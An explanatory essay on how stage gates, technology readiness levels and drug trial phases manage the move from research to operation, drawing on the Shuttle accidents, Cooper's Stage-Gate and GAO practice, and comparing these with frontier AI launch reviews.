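# Stage gates, technology readiness levels and drug development phases, and how frontier AI launch reviews compare

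## Research prototypes, working systems and the handoff between them

Stage gates, technology readiness levels and clinical trial phases are formal methods for deciding when something developed in research may be put to practical use. Companies use stage gates to steer new products, space and defence agencies use readiness levels to rate technologies, and drug developers test candidate medicines in phases overseen by a regulator. More recently, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier AI developers, have begun holding their own reviews before putting a model into use. All of these practices distinguish between finding out whether something works and relying on it.

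A research artifact is something people build to find out whether an idea works, such as a prototype, a candidate drug or a newly trained model. Controlled operation is routine use under fixed procedures, with known limits, monitoring and named people responsible. An object can move from research to controlled operation without changing, but people have to treat it differently. If a new type of battery cell runs hot on its fortieth charge, the chemist who built it finds the heat useful because it points to something her calculations missed. She may rewrite the charging procedure that afternoon and overheat the next cell on purpose, and she would learn very little if she had to follow a fixed manual. In a hospital's backup power supply, the same heat is a fault. The technician there follows a written procedure, takes the cell out of service and reports it, because experimenting with it would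 endanger patients.

When a prototype moves from research into operation, the prototype itself is the easiest thing to hand over. The people who receive it also need to know its limits: the conditions under which the builders tested it, the failures they saw, and the conditions they never tried. Much of this knowledge is in the builders' heads and notebooks and is easily lost. Responsibility also has to pass to someone who will answer for what the prototype does from then on. That person needs the authority to withdraw it when it behaves in a way nobody foresaw, even if customers are waiting, because otherwise they take the blame for decisions that others make.

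### The Space Shuttle becomes "operational"

The American Space Shuttle is the best-documented case of an organisation announcing this change before it had happened. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident* (2003), the first part of the official inquiry into the loss of Columbia, NASA had justified the programme with a forecast of 50 missions a year. NASA tested the engines, boosters, fuel tank and orbiter separately on the ground and relied on analytical models to certify the assembled vehicle. Unlike the builders of earlier American spacecraft, it made no uncrewed orbital test flight, so the first launch, in April 1981, tested the whole system with two astronauts aboard. Three more flights followed in fifteen months. When the fourth flight landed on 4 July 1982, President Reagan announced that "The test flights are over" and that the orbiters would be "fully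 operational" from the next flight (Reagan Library, 1982).

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave two reasons why the Shuttle was declared operational so early, neither of them a finding about the vehicle. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as developmental. It was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for satellite launches, and was selling commercial launches for $42 million, less than a third of what they cost it.

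Calling the shuttle "operational" had practical consequences, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident gave the fullest account of them in its 1986 report. NASA began to speed up the launch schedule once the test flights ended, and by 1985 it was projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed nine in 1985, and that rate already strained the system. During development, staff had checked and rechecked every detail of each flight. The Commission thought this laborious method right for a vehicle still in development, but it was too slow for the flight rate NASA had promised. To replace it, experts had to work out which steps they could safely standardise, but they were also busy preparing the next launch. Spare parts ran short, and the two crew simulators could support at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Henry Hartsfield, who had flown the fourth mission and praised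 a "fully operational space transportation system" at the landing ceremony, told the Commission that without the accident, somebody would soon have had to delay a launch because the crew had not finished training.

NASA also narrowed its reporting rules in 1983. Until then, the project offices managing each piece of flight-critical hardware had to report all problems and trends to the managers of the whole Shuttle programme. Afterwards, they had to report only problems with shared hardware and with the interfaces between parts. The safety director who submitted the change explained in a May 1986 memo, examined by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, that the old rules were not productive for the "operational phase". He was recalling his motive after the accident, but the memo is the most direct link on record between the "operational" label and a lost safeguard.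 Damage or leakage at the O-rings, the rubber seals in the main joints of the booster rockets, then became more common. Engineers had found one case in the first nine flights, but more than half the missions from the tenth to the twenty-fifth had one. Nobody analysed the trend. On the twenty-fifth flight, in January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

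NASA had lost nearly everything that a handoff should carry with the object. Engineers had classed the joint since 1982 as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle, yet most of the problem reports listed it as having a working backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that key managers could not make an informed decision. After severe seal erosion on one flight in 1985, the next six flights were under a formal launch constraint, meaning that the problem was serious enough to justify not flying. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did not tell anyone outside the centre about the constraint. Responsibility was also spread too widely, since every responsible party signed at a Flight Readiness Review before each launch. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's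 inquiry, concluded that a process built on consensus and so many signatures in effect made no one accountable.

### What the Columbia investigators criticised

After 1986 NASA stopped describing the Shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is. Richard Truly, who ran NASA's space flight office when flights resumed, said that staff would always have to treat it as a research and development test programme. He added, "I don't think calling it operational fooled anybody within the program", but he thought the label had misled the public.

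The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA, now using the Shuttle to serve the International Space Station, still scheduled flights as though it could have one ready on or near any date it chose. In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and concluded that NASA could supervise its contractors considerably less. It also wanted NASA to freeze the design and shrink the safety organisation "without reducing safety". NASA's own Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel objected that calling the Shuttle mature suggested complacency and that the vehicle might never be mature enough for a frozen design. NASA's leaders took the Kraft committee's advice and handed most operations to a single contractor. Budget cuts had begun shrinking the workforce before the committee met, and it fell from about 30,000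 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002.

Meanwhile, pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the external fuel tank and hitting the orbiter, which the design did not allow. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that managers treated the Shuttle as operational, while engineers worked on what was really an experimental vehicle and expected many anomalies on every mission, so one more did not alarm them. NASA came to treat each flight that survived a foam strike as evidence that strikes were tolerable. A research programme should have responded to a large strike in October 2002 with experiments, but NASA ran no tests of what such foam would do to the leading edge of a wing. A strictly run operation should have grounded the fleet until somebody fixed the breach of the design specification. NASA set a deadline for corrective action, postponed it past the next flight and then past Columbia's,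 and kept flying. It tolerated anomalies as a research programme would while keeping to an operational schedule. Columbia disintegrated on re-entry on 1 February 2003.

The Board's executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published, lists "mischaracterization of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organisational causes of the accident. It also lists years of tight budgets, shifting priorities and schedule pressure, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the mischaracterization from theirs. Truly's remark and the events after 1986 suggest that the word "operational" itself had limited effect. NASA stopped using the word but kept the timetable, the thinner oversight and the habit of accepting known flaws, and it lost a second vehicle. The investigators were also judging in hindsight, and they conceded that each decision to fly had seemed correct on its own.

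In *A Look Ahead* (2003), the closing part of its inquiry, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board supported a return to flight as soon as safety allowed and wrote that the present Shuttle was "not inherently unsafe". It asked NASA to operate the Shuttle as a developmental vehicle by searching for the next eroding seal or falling piece of foam, putting concern about risk ahead of the schedule, and allowing departures from design standards only after a rigorous review. On this view, people can use a research artifact for serious work as long as they keep treating it as a research artifact.

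### Older methods and a newer object

Phase gates come from product development. Thamhain (2000), in *Accelerating product developments via phase-gate processes*, describes a typical version, which he derives from Robert Cooper's Stage-Gate concept. A project runs through stages, or phases: concept, detailed design, pilot production, launch, and field support. Each stage is meant to produce the evidence for a decision at the gate that follows. The work cannot pass the gate until a named person or body has judged that evidence against criteria set beforehand. Thamhain recommends that the reviewers be the people who will eventually receive the work, and that they follow it from early on so that they have time to learn its limits before they become responsible for it. He also reports that results were mixed, and that in some companies the process moved accountability away from the project team.

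Technology readiness levels rate how mature a technology is, and others decide whether to proceed with it. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first scale in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency adopted today's nine in the 1990s. Level 1 is the first step from a scientific result towards an application, and level 9 is a technology that works as part of a larger system in actual use. NASA's example of level 9 is the fuel cell that made electricity aboard the Shuttle. If an engineer proposed a major improvement to that cell, the improved design would start at level 1 while the old one stayed at 9. A score can apply to just one component of a system. The fuel cell was at level 9, but the Columbia investigators still considered the Shuttle itself developmental.

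Clinical phases are the stages of testing a drug in people. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to learn what doses the body tolerates. In phase 2 they look for signs that it helps patients, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in much larger groups, often thousands of people. A public authority then decides whether the company may sell it. Phase 4 covers studies done once doctors are prescribing the drug. People are already taking the drug in the first three phases, but under research rules, with consent, close observation and a limit on how many people take it.

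A frontier AI model begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text or other data in an enormous collection. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Evaluation tests what the model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Release opens the model to customers, and updates then change or replace it, sometimes within weeks.

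The handoff in this sequence is hard to locate. An aircraft leaves the factory and a drug goes to the pharmacy, but a trained model is a file of numbers, and the copy that answers customers can be identical to the one researchers were testing the week before. The builder and the operator are often the same company. Internal deployment is partly research, because staff are still discovering what the model does, and partly operation, because they rely on it for real work. A model with access to tools can also do damage outside the laboratory while it is still being tested.

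An organisation needs to know where research ends and operation begins because each needs different rules. Researchers can change procedures daily and welcome failures because nobody outside depends on the result yet, while operators can insist on fixed procedures because they no longer need to learn so fast. An organisation that is unsure where the boundary lies can impose operational strictness on everything, which stifles research, or carry research habits into service, as happened with the Space Shuttle's foam and O-rings. The handoff can happen in stages, as in drug trials, which spread it over years. This works because everyone involved knows which rules apply in each phase.

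Frontier AI developers set their own boundaries between stages by holding reviews before training, internal use and launch. Do these reviews serve the same purpose as gates, readiness levels and clinical phases in other fields, and what is lost when a developer completes them in days or weeks?

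## What makes a review a gate

The word "gate" in product development comes mostly from Robert Cooper, a chemical engineer who became a business professor at McMaster University in Canada. As a junior academic, he asked for a grant to do quantitative research, but the official in charge of the money told him to write stories about successful innovators instead. One of the first people he interviewed, a senior manager at General Electric, described new product development as a series of information-gathering activities that reduce uncertainty. Cooper writes in *The Evolution of StageGate* that this conversation laid the foundation for his system. He watched project teams at large firms take successful products to market, wrote down what they did, and first used the name Stage-Gate in print in 1988.

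*Stage-Gate®* (Cooper, 2026) sets out the current version, in which a major project goes through five stages after the initial idea. The team first scopes the market and the technology quickly, mostly from existing information. It then builds a business case from customer research, feasibility studies and financial estimates. In development it makes a working prototype, and in testing it runs field trials and trial production. The fifth stage is launch, with full production and sales. Each stage costs more than the one before, and Cooper compares the sequence to five-card stud poker, where the bets grow as the players see more cards.

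There is a gate before each stage. The team brings deliverables that it and its managers specified in advance, such as test results and a financial forecast. Senior managers, whom Cooper calls gatekeepers, judge the project against two sorts of criteria. Must-meet criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the product would be legal to sell, and a single no is enough to stop the project. The gatekeepers score the should-meet criteria and use the totals to compare projects. A typical scorecard in Cooper's *Winning at new products* (2006) covers strategic fit, advantage over rival products, the attractiveness of the market, use of the company's existing strengths, technical feasibility, and reward against risk.

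The gatekeepers then choose one of four outcomes. "Go" releases the people and money for the next stage and sets the date of the next gate. "Kill" ends the project, "hold" suspends it, and "recycle" sends the team back to redo work from the stage just finished. The gatekeepers control the staff and budget for the next stage, so they can enforce a refusal by withholding them.

In *The Stage-Gate Model*, Cooper wants one team with members from every department to take the product from idea to market and remain accountable for it after launch. Routine managers take over only after the company has formally reviewed how the launch went.

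### NASA's phases and decision points

Cooper traces his method to NASA's phased project planning, which began dividing engineering projects into phases in the 1960s. By his account, NASA's reviewers checked between phases whether a project was ready to continue, but didn't decide whether it was still worth continuing. Cooper has an interest in making the older method look incomplete, since he sells its successor, but NASA's later changes lend his account some support.

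NASA rewrote its project rules in the 2000s, after government auditors had criticised the earlier arrangements. The new rules introduced key decision points, at which a designated official, the decision authority, decides whether a project may enter the next phase. A digest for staff at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center called this probably the biggest change and said it would "force a conscious decision" by management. The official can approve a project subject to liens, which are conditions it must meet within an agreed time. NASA may send a project that fails "back to the drawing board".

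An independent Standing Review Board conducts the reviews, according to NASA's *General FAQs* on the rules. The decision authority therefore does not have to rely on the project's own account of itself. The same board follows a project throughout its life, and at Goddard it replaced overlapping boards whose members sometimes outnumbered the people working on the project. NASA also added formal protection for dissenting opinions, which NASA (2013) traced to the findings of the Columbia investigators. Both the boards and the decision points still appear in NASA's *SRB Handbook* (2023).

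### What a refusal is worth

A simple calculation shows what a company gains from a gate. Suppose each product costs $1 million to research and $10 million to develop, and one in five succeeds and brings in $30 million. Without a gate, the company develops everything it researches. It then spends $11 million per product and gets back an average of 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million, for an average loss of $5 million.

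Now suppose the company can buy a test, also for 1, that shows after the research whether a project will succeed. It spends 2 on every project but pays for development only for the one in five that will succeed, so it now gains 2 per project on average. Real tests make mistakes, so suppose one bad project in ten passes. Bad projects are 80% of the total, so 8% of all projects are failures that the company develops. They cost it an average of 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 per project and reduce the gain to 1.2.

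| Arrangement | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | −1 − 10 + 0.2 × 30 | −5 |
| Perfect test, and managers act on it | −1 − 1 + 0.2 × (30 − 10) | +2 |
| One bad project in ten passes | 2 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 | +1.2 |
| Managers approve every project | −1 − 1 − 10 + 0.2 × 30 | −6 |

All of the improvement comes from avoided development costs. If managers run the test but approve every project anyway, they lose more than they would with no gate, because they have also paid for the test. The company breaks even when a quarter of the bad projects get through. The average gain would also fall to zero if the test stopped every bad project and half of the good ones.

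Cooper recommends a decision tree much like this one for real projects, with a probability and a payoff for each branch. He also warns that estimates of sales, cost and time are poorest early in a project, when managers make the most important decisions. The calculation counts only the company's own money. Including harm to other people would increase the loss from each bad project that passes.

### Five conditions

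A review can produce this gain only if it keeps bad projects out of the next stage. The five conditions below draw on the arithmetic and on Cooper's and NASA's practice, but neither Cooper nor NASA lists them in this form.

1. Somebody writes the criteria before the evidence arrives. People who have already seen a disappointing result can easily persuade themselves that it was never important, and more bad projects then pass.

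2. The project team does not control the evidence alone. Its members know the product best, but they usually want it to go ahead. A respondent from a major consumer products firm told Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, that sales targets were often too ambitious because teams wanted to "showcase their projects" and secure funding.

3. A named person or body makes the decision and is able to refuse. This takes authority over money or staff, and enough independence to disappoint colleagues who have worked on the project for years.

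4. The next stage cannot begin without the decision. If the team has already spent the 10 by the time the managers meet, they have nothing left to save.

5. The object that goes ahead is the one that the reviewers examined. Suppose that a team tests one design, gets approval, and then develops a different one whose chance of success is again one in five. The company still pays for the test and still develops one project in five, but the test has told it nothing about the new design. It now loses 2.8 on average.

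Cooper himself relaxes the fourth condition. He lets teams train the sales force and order raw materials before the last gate if they weigh the cost of delay against what they would waste if the gatekeepers cancelled the project. That is reasonable while the sums are small and the company can still stop. But each early commitment makes cancelling more expensive, and managers who have already bought the materials may find it hard to leave them unused.

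Many useful reviews, such as status meetings where managers find out how a project is going, do not meet these conditions. In *Winning at new products*, a Product Mastery Now interview, Cooper complains that companies often decide to go ahead by asking only whether a project is on schedule and on budget. A project can be both even if nobody should buy the product.

In a disclosure, the developer tells outsiders what it found. They may use it to criticise the product or avoid it, and the prospect of publication may make the developer more careful, but publishing a bad result does not stop a launch. A checklist is a record that people completed tasks, and its value depends on how the items are worded. An engineer can truthfully tick "battery tested at high temperature" even if the battery caught fire during the test. If the item reads "battery ran for 500 hours at 60 degrees without a fault",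 the engineer has to leave it blank. Must-meet criteria are a checklist of this stricter kind, so a checklist can form part of a gate if somebody has to act on any item left blank.

Formal language does not make a review a gate either. The Shuttle flew six missions while a formal launch constraint was in place. The Columbia investigators thought the Shuttle's Flight Readiness Reviews left nobody accountable.

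### Evidence for gates, much of it from Cooper

Most of the favourable research comes from Cooper and his collaborators. In *An Investigation into the New Product Process*, Cooper and Kleinschmidt (1986) collected the histories of 252 new products at 123 firms. They showed each firm a list of 13 activities, from first screening onwards, and asked which it had carried out and how well. Practice varied widely. Cooper and Kleinschmidt advised firms to put more effort into market studies, initial screening and early market assessment, but acknowledged that the activities could not guarantee success. The firms were reporting on their own work, and may well have remembered successful products as better managed than failures. The study is good evidence that firms neglected early preparatory work, but it did not test whether the power to refuse a project improves results.

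Cooper also has a financial interest in the method. He holds the Stage-Gate trademark in Canada and Europe, and Stage-Gate International, a company he co-founded and once ran, holds it in the United States and sells services based on the method. Some of his claims have weak support, though his financial interest doesn't make his findings wrong. In his 2026 description of the system, he cites a Wikipedia article for the claim that companies using it often shortened development by 30%. He has also presented a comparison between companies as an effect of the gates. In 2012, he and Edgett cited a market research study in which consumer goods companies with rigorous gates had six times the new-product sales of companies with looser gates and heavy executive involvement. A year later, in the interview Five is' *Stage-Gate* (2013), he said that a rigorous system "increases" such sales by a factor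 of 6.5.

The 2012 survey by Cooper and Edgett is more informative, though it has similar weaknesses. They sent questionnaires to members of a productivity association and to their own institute's mailing list, and got 211 usable replies. Businesses rated their own performance from 0 to 10. Among the best performers (about 27 businesses), 90% had a clearly defined development process, compared with 44.4% of the worst. The gap was proportionally wider for actual use, with 60% of the best performers and 18.5% of the worst saying they used their process heavily. But successful companies may simply have more time and money for orderly procedures. Cooper and Edgett also wrote that earlier work had left "a lack of hard evidence" about which form of governance works best or whether it matters.

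Cooper is harsher about how companies run their gates. He complains that many gates never kill anything because nobody will say no, and he has called for "gates with teeth" that weed out weak projects before a company spends more on them. Cooper and Zhao (2026) report in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* that only 30% of projects approved for development succeed in the market. In the worked example, which uses an invented one-in-five chance of success, a rate that low would mean that well over half of the bad projects were passing the gate and the company was losing money. We can't work out how much real gates achieve from the 30% alone, because we don't know how the rejected projects would have done.

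Escalating commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action, helps explain why managers rarely kill projects. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students play executives dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students whose own chosen division did badly gave it more in the next round than students who had inherited the same bad choice from someone else. The money was imaginary, so we can't infer how strong the effect is in a real firm. But the result suggests that the manager who approved a project at one gate is a poor choice to judge it alone at the next.

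Companies can resist this tendency. In December 2006 Pfizer dropped torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had already spent about $800 million, after a large trial found more deaths among the patients taking it. An independent board monitored the trial data, so the judgement did not depend on people who had championed the drug.

*Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008) provides the most serious evidence against strict gates. It surveyed 120 projects that had used Stage-Gate. Where managers repeatedly applied strict, objective criteria, projects became less flexible and teams failed to learn, particularly when technology was changing fast. That failure to learn hurt sales of novel products. This may be because a team that will be judged against its original plan at the next gate has little reason to find out that customers want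 something else.

This result complicates the first of the five conditions, which requires criteria to be written in advance. Sethi and Iqbal relied on a survey and measured success in the market, so they did not show that strict criteria make products less safe. They also had no projects without gates for comparison. Still, their results suggest limiting advance criteria to what a product must achieve or must not do, and leaving the team free to change the design. How much freedom helps may also depend on the team's experience. Robey, Hellman and colleagues (2019), in *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development*, found that experienced teams benefit more from flexibility and inexperienced ones from structure, although each needs some of both.

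### Cooper's reply to the critics

Cooper has been loosening his system for decades. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, he criticised the gated processes of the time as slow and bureaucratic and proposed "fuzzy gates" that let a project proceed on conditions. He also recalls a researcher telling him, "Your process is killing my project!" The researcher was studying a new substance and had to produce a business case before he knew what it would be used for. Cooper responded with separate versions of Stage-Gate for small projects, moderate-risk improvements and basic technology development. In 2013 he still conceded that critics were "partly right" that the system suited product improvements better than "game-changing" innovations.

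His main answer since then has been to combine stage gates with Agile, a way of developing software in short cycles called sprints. In each sprint the team builds something, shows it to customers, and revises its plans. Software sprints often last two weeks, while manufacturers such as DuPont and Corning need one to three months to produce anything worth showing. The sprints take place within stages, and the gates between stages remain. A team can change its design many times without asking permission, but it still needs the gatekeepers' approval to move on to a more expensive stage. This deals with part of Sethi and Iqbal's objection, as long as the gatekeepers do not hold the team to a plan that the sprints have made outdated.

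Cooper and Zhao go much further. They argue that AI lets firms prototype and test in days rather than months, so managers should worry less about choosing correctly at the start. Gatekeepers should ask whether there is a good reason not to continue and, if there is none, give a "Conditional Go" with further tests to follow. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the project. Sethi and Iqbal had earlier found that a similar relaxation, in which managers judged projects conditionally at the gate, did not reduce the harm done by strict criteria.

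The worked example gives some support to Cooper and Zhao. If development costs 1 instead of 10, the company gains 4 on average with no gate and 3.8 with a perfect one, because the test now costs more than the failures it prevents. With the other figures unchanged, the gate is worth having only when development costs more than 1.25. A firm that can build and withdraw a product cheaply may do better to launch it without a gate, as long as a failure costs only the firm's own money.

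Cooper and Zhao recognise that when projects go ahead by default, the process can become a "perpetual-go machine", in which a project moves from sprint to sprint and nobody seriously reconsiders it. They propose a dashboard that shows gatekeepers each project's prospects every day, so they can call a review as soon as the figures worsen. They looked for one designed for new product development but found none on the market.

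## Technology readiness levels and what they can measure

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a single number that summarizes what a technology has done so far and under what conditions, which gatekeepers need to know when deciding whether to fund the next stage. Stan Sadin devised a seven-level scale in 1974, but it had no formal definitions until 1989, which may be why the National Research Council's *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* (2008) dates it to the 1980s. *Technology Readiness Levels*, a NASA white paper by Mankins (1995), set out the nine levels that engineers use now. The added levels require the finished system to pass its tests and then work on a mission.

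### One device, nine levels

The table uses the example of a spacecraft solar array made with a new light-sensitive material. The level 5 test comes from Mankins, and the other rows extend his example in line with his definitions.

| Level | Requirement | The solar array |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles | Physicists measure how well the new material turns light into electricity |
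| 2 | Someone has formulated an application | An engineer proposes a more efficient array, with no experiment or detailed analysis behind it yet |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory experiments support the concept | Small samples produce about as much power as the calculations predicted |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | A few cells, wired together on a bench, run a small load |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Cells in a real array blanket, with power supplies and supports, work in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight |
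| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment | A prototype of the whole array survives launch vibration, then unfolds and works in the chamber |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | A prototype at or near full size unfolds and produces power in orbit |
| 8 | The actual system is complete and has passed its qualification tests | The array for the mission passes its tests on the spacecraft |
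| 9 | The actual system has worked on a mission | The array powers the spacecraft in service |

A technology usually takes years to move up through the readiness levels. The saw-toothed nozzles that quieten some jet engines went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which a NASA manager called "almost meteoric".

Testing between levels 4 and 7 settles most of the doubt about a technology. At level 4 the cells have worked on a bench, at room temperature and in air, with whatever equipment the laboratory had. Level 5 puts them in a relevant environment, meaning test conditions that reproduce the most important stresses of real use. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tells assessors to derive these conditions from whatever in the real environment could make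 the technology fail. For the array, that includes vacuum and repeated swings between heat and cold. The tests cover only the conditions on the assessors' list, so if nobody thinks to include the electric charge that can build up on surfaces in orbit, the array can reach level 6 without being tested for it.

At level 6, engineers still test in the relevant environment, but they test a prototype that resembles the final system instead of separate components. Parts that worked separately may now interfere with each other. The US Department of Energy, which uses readiness levels for plants that treat radioactive waste, describes this step as the move from laboratory scale to engineering scale, where engineers learn how size affects performance. Some technologies have to be tested in space even to reach level 6. Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through a spray of liquid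 droplets. A working model has to fly because the radiator's success depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature acting together.

A level 7 test takes place in the real environment, which exposes the technology even to stresses the engineers forgot to list. It is also expensive. Mankins estimated that a level 6 demonstration on the ground costs a fraction as much. He wrote that projects had not always carried out level 7, and would normally do so only when a technology was critical to the mission and fairly risky. GAO generally wants level 7 before a technology goes into a larger system, but accepts level 6 where testing in the real environment is impractical, as it often is in space. Assessors may therefore have to accept weaker evidence for the environments that are hardest to simulate.

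### How assessors arrive at a score

GAO divides a readiness assessment into five steps. First, the programme manager or the technology's developer drafts a plan that sets the definitions, the evidence the assessors will accept and how they will handle disagreements. A team of three to five specialists then reviews the plan. For an assessment that will inform a major decision, the specialists should come from outside the programme and sign statements of independence. But the programme manager often recruits them, so their independence depends partly on the person whose project they are judging. Where outside experts are scarce, GAO recommends a separate board to check the team's work.

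In the second step, the team decides which technologies to score, since most of the thousands of parts in a large weapon system are ordinary. GAO calls a technology critical if it is new, or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its performance requirements on time and within budget. The programme manager usually draws up the first list by going through a breakdown of the whole system and asking two sets of questions about each element. One set covers technical matters, such as whether anyone has modified the technology or will use it in a different environment. The other covers consequences, such as whether a poor understanding of the technology could delay the programme. An element with at least one "yes" in each set becomes a candidate. The team then confirms or changes the list and records why it left other technologies out.

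A readiness assessment scores only the technologies a programme lists as critical, so leaving one out can make the programme look more mature than it is. GAO found that the US Navy had left out several critical technologies in its 2015 assessment of the Columbia-class submarine, a $126 billion programme. GAO concluded that Congress might not have had full information about the risks while it was committing money.

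Next, the team scores the technology. It agrees with the programme manager on what would count as proof of each level, examines the test reports and interviews the people who ran the tests. To award level 6, for example, it looks for results from a prototype close to the final design in performance, weight and volume, and an account of who tested it, what went wrong and how the test conditions differed from real use. The team can ask for more evidence, or refuse to assign a level if the tests were inadequate.

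The fourth step is the report, which gives each technology's level and the evidence for it. Managers check the facts and reply in writing, and anyone who disagrees with a score must give evidence. In the last step, officials use the findings. If a technology is less mature than they expected, they can switch to a proven alternative, pay for more development, or revise the schedule and budget. They should act soon, because the experts GAO consulted thought a score stays valid for only one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

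### When a score becomes a gate

A TRL is only a measurement unless someone ties a decision to it. Project managers often commission assessments just to find out how their projects are progressing, and in those cases a low score doesn't stop the work.

American defence law ties a stage gate to technology readiness. As GAO described the rule in 2020, a major defence programme could not pass Milestone B, the start of full development, until a designated official certified that its technology had worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6. The official could waive the requirement on national security grounds but had to give Congress the reasons within 30 days. GAO recommends a stricter threshold at this point, level 7, because it found that programmes starting with immature technology tended to cost more and finish late.

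When a decision depends on the score, people also have a reason to inflate it. GAO heard anecdotal reports of programme managers influencing scores under budget or schedule pressure, and warned that contractors may be too optimistic about their technology before they win a contract. Some agencies use standard questionnaires, called TRL calculators, that turn answers into a level. Supporters like them because different teams can repeat the process, while critics fear that assessors will tick boxes instead of thinking about the evidence.

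### What the number leaves out

The levels are ordinal, so they give an order but not distances. A technology at level 6 is more ready than one at level 3, but not twice as ready, and going from 6 to 7 may take far more work than going from 3 to 4. Averages can therefore mislead. A system with one part at level 9 and another at level 3 averages 6, as does a system with both parts at 6. But the first system has one part that has flown and another that has only reached laboratory experiments, while the second has two prototypes that have worked under realistic stress.

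GAO avoids averaging by giving a group of technologies the level of its least mature member. The first system then scores 3 and the second 6. This is safer but loses information too, since a system with only one part at level 3 gets the same score as one with every part at level 3, so decision-makers also need the separate scores.

A proven part can also lose readiness in a new setting. Years of use on a ship do not show that a pump will work in a desert. Familiarity makes this easy to miss. In 2002, GAO found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of critical technologies in its Crusader artillery system. The Defense Department thought the Army had failed to list all of these technologies partly because it had long experience with some of them. Upgrades can lower readiness too. NASA would return an improved Shuttle fuel cell to level 1, whereas Mankins wrote only that an upgrade starts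 over at the appropriate level.

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) don't score integration separately. The higher levels require a working system, so reaching them involves testing some of the connections between parts, but assessors usually score a few critical technologies rather than the whole system. In 2006, researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a system readiness level, calculated from the TRLs and a new scale for how well each pair of technologies works together.

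In one early version of the method, Brian Sauser and colleagues divided every level by 9 to get numbers between 0 and 1. If a system has two parts with readiness *a* and *b*, and the connection between them scores *c*, the first part gets (*a* + *cb*)/2 and the second gets (*b* + *ca*)/2. The system's score is the average of the two, or (1 + *c*)(*a* + *b*)/4. With a connection at level 6, *c* is 2/3, and parts at levels 9 and 3 give a system score of 0.56, the same as two parts at level 6. The formula accounts for the connection but, like a simple average, can hide a part's low readiness.

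In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), Edouard Kujawski made the general objection that the method multiplies and adds ranks as though they were quantities, so its results can mislead the people who rely on them. Its supporters have revised it since 2006. GAO reported in 2020 that several programmes had used it successfully, though it had a much shorter record than TRLs.

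### The scale outside the space programme

Mihály Héder's *From NASA to EU* (2017) traces the scale from space engineering to European research funding and argues that it became less concrete and less sophisticated as it spread. Definitions that GAO collected from American agencies support this argument. For level 7, the Defense Department requires a prototype in an operational environment, while the Department of Energy requires a full-scale prototype in a relevant one. The Department of Transportation's level 9 includes adoption by users, which depends on price and habit as well as whether the technology works. Even NASA's 2013 definitions, as GAO prints them, use "operational environment" in the heading for level 6 but "relevant environment" in the description.

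The scale has also produced many offshoots. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), which adapts TRLs to autonomous spacecraft, lists separate scales for algorithms, manufacturing, commercialisation, data and human factors, among others. Each may be useful to specialists, but readers need to know which scale a "level 6" comes from to interpret it.

Practitioners have trouble even with the original scale. Alison Olechowski, Steven Eppinger and Nitin Joglekar interviewed employees of seven organisations for *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (2015) and identified 15 difficulties, which they grouped under system complexity, planning and review, and assessment validity. So few organisations cannot establish how common each difficulty is, but the three groups match the weaknesses that GAO's guide tries to correct.

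### Readiness levels for machine learning

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data, so they can fail when the data change even if nobody changes the software. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022; preprint 2021) adapts the scale to this problem. Its levels run from 0, for theoretical work, to 9, for a deployed system that its owners monitor and update.

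Lavin and colleagues attach a review to every level, which turns the scale into a series of gates, and the reviewers change as the work matures. The head of the laboratory alone reviews level 0, fellow researchers review level 1, and engineers from outside the research group join at level 3. At level 4 the team must show the model working on real data from a possible application and discuss the harm it might do. Level 5 is the handoff from research to product development. They want it to be hard to pass because the organisation then commits serious resources, and they complain that companies commonly skip it and push a model straight into a product.

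The later reviews cover the system around the model. Reviewers check legal compliance at level 6, and data pipelines and test suites at level 7. Before level 8 is complete, the team may run the model in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but nobody acts on its output. A panel representing everyone with a stake in the system then reviews each requirement and decides whether to deploy. Teams can also return to earlier levels, and a model that performs poorly on real data may go back to research without anyone treating the project as a failure.

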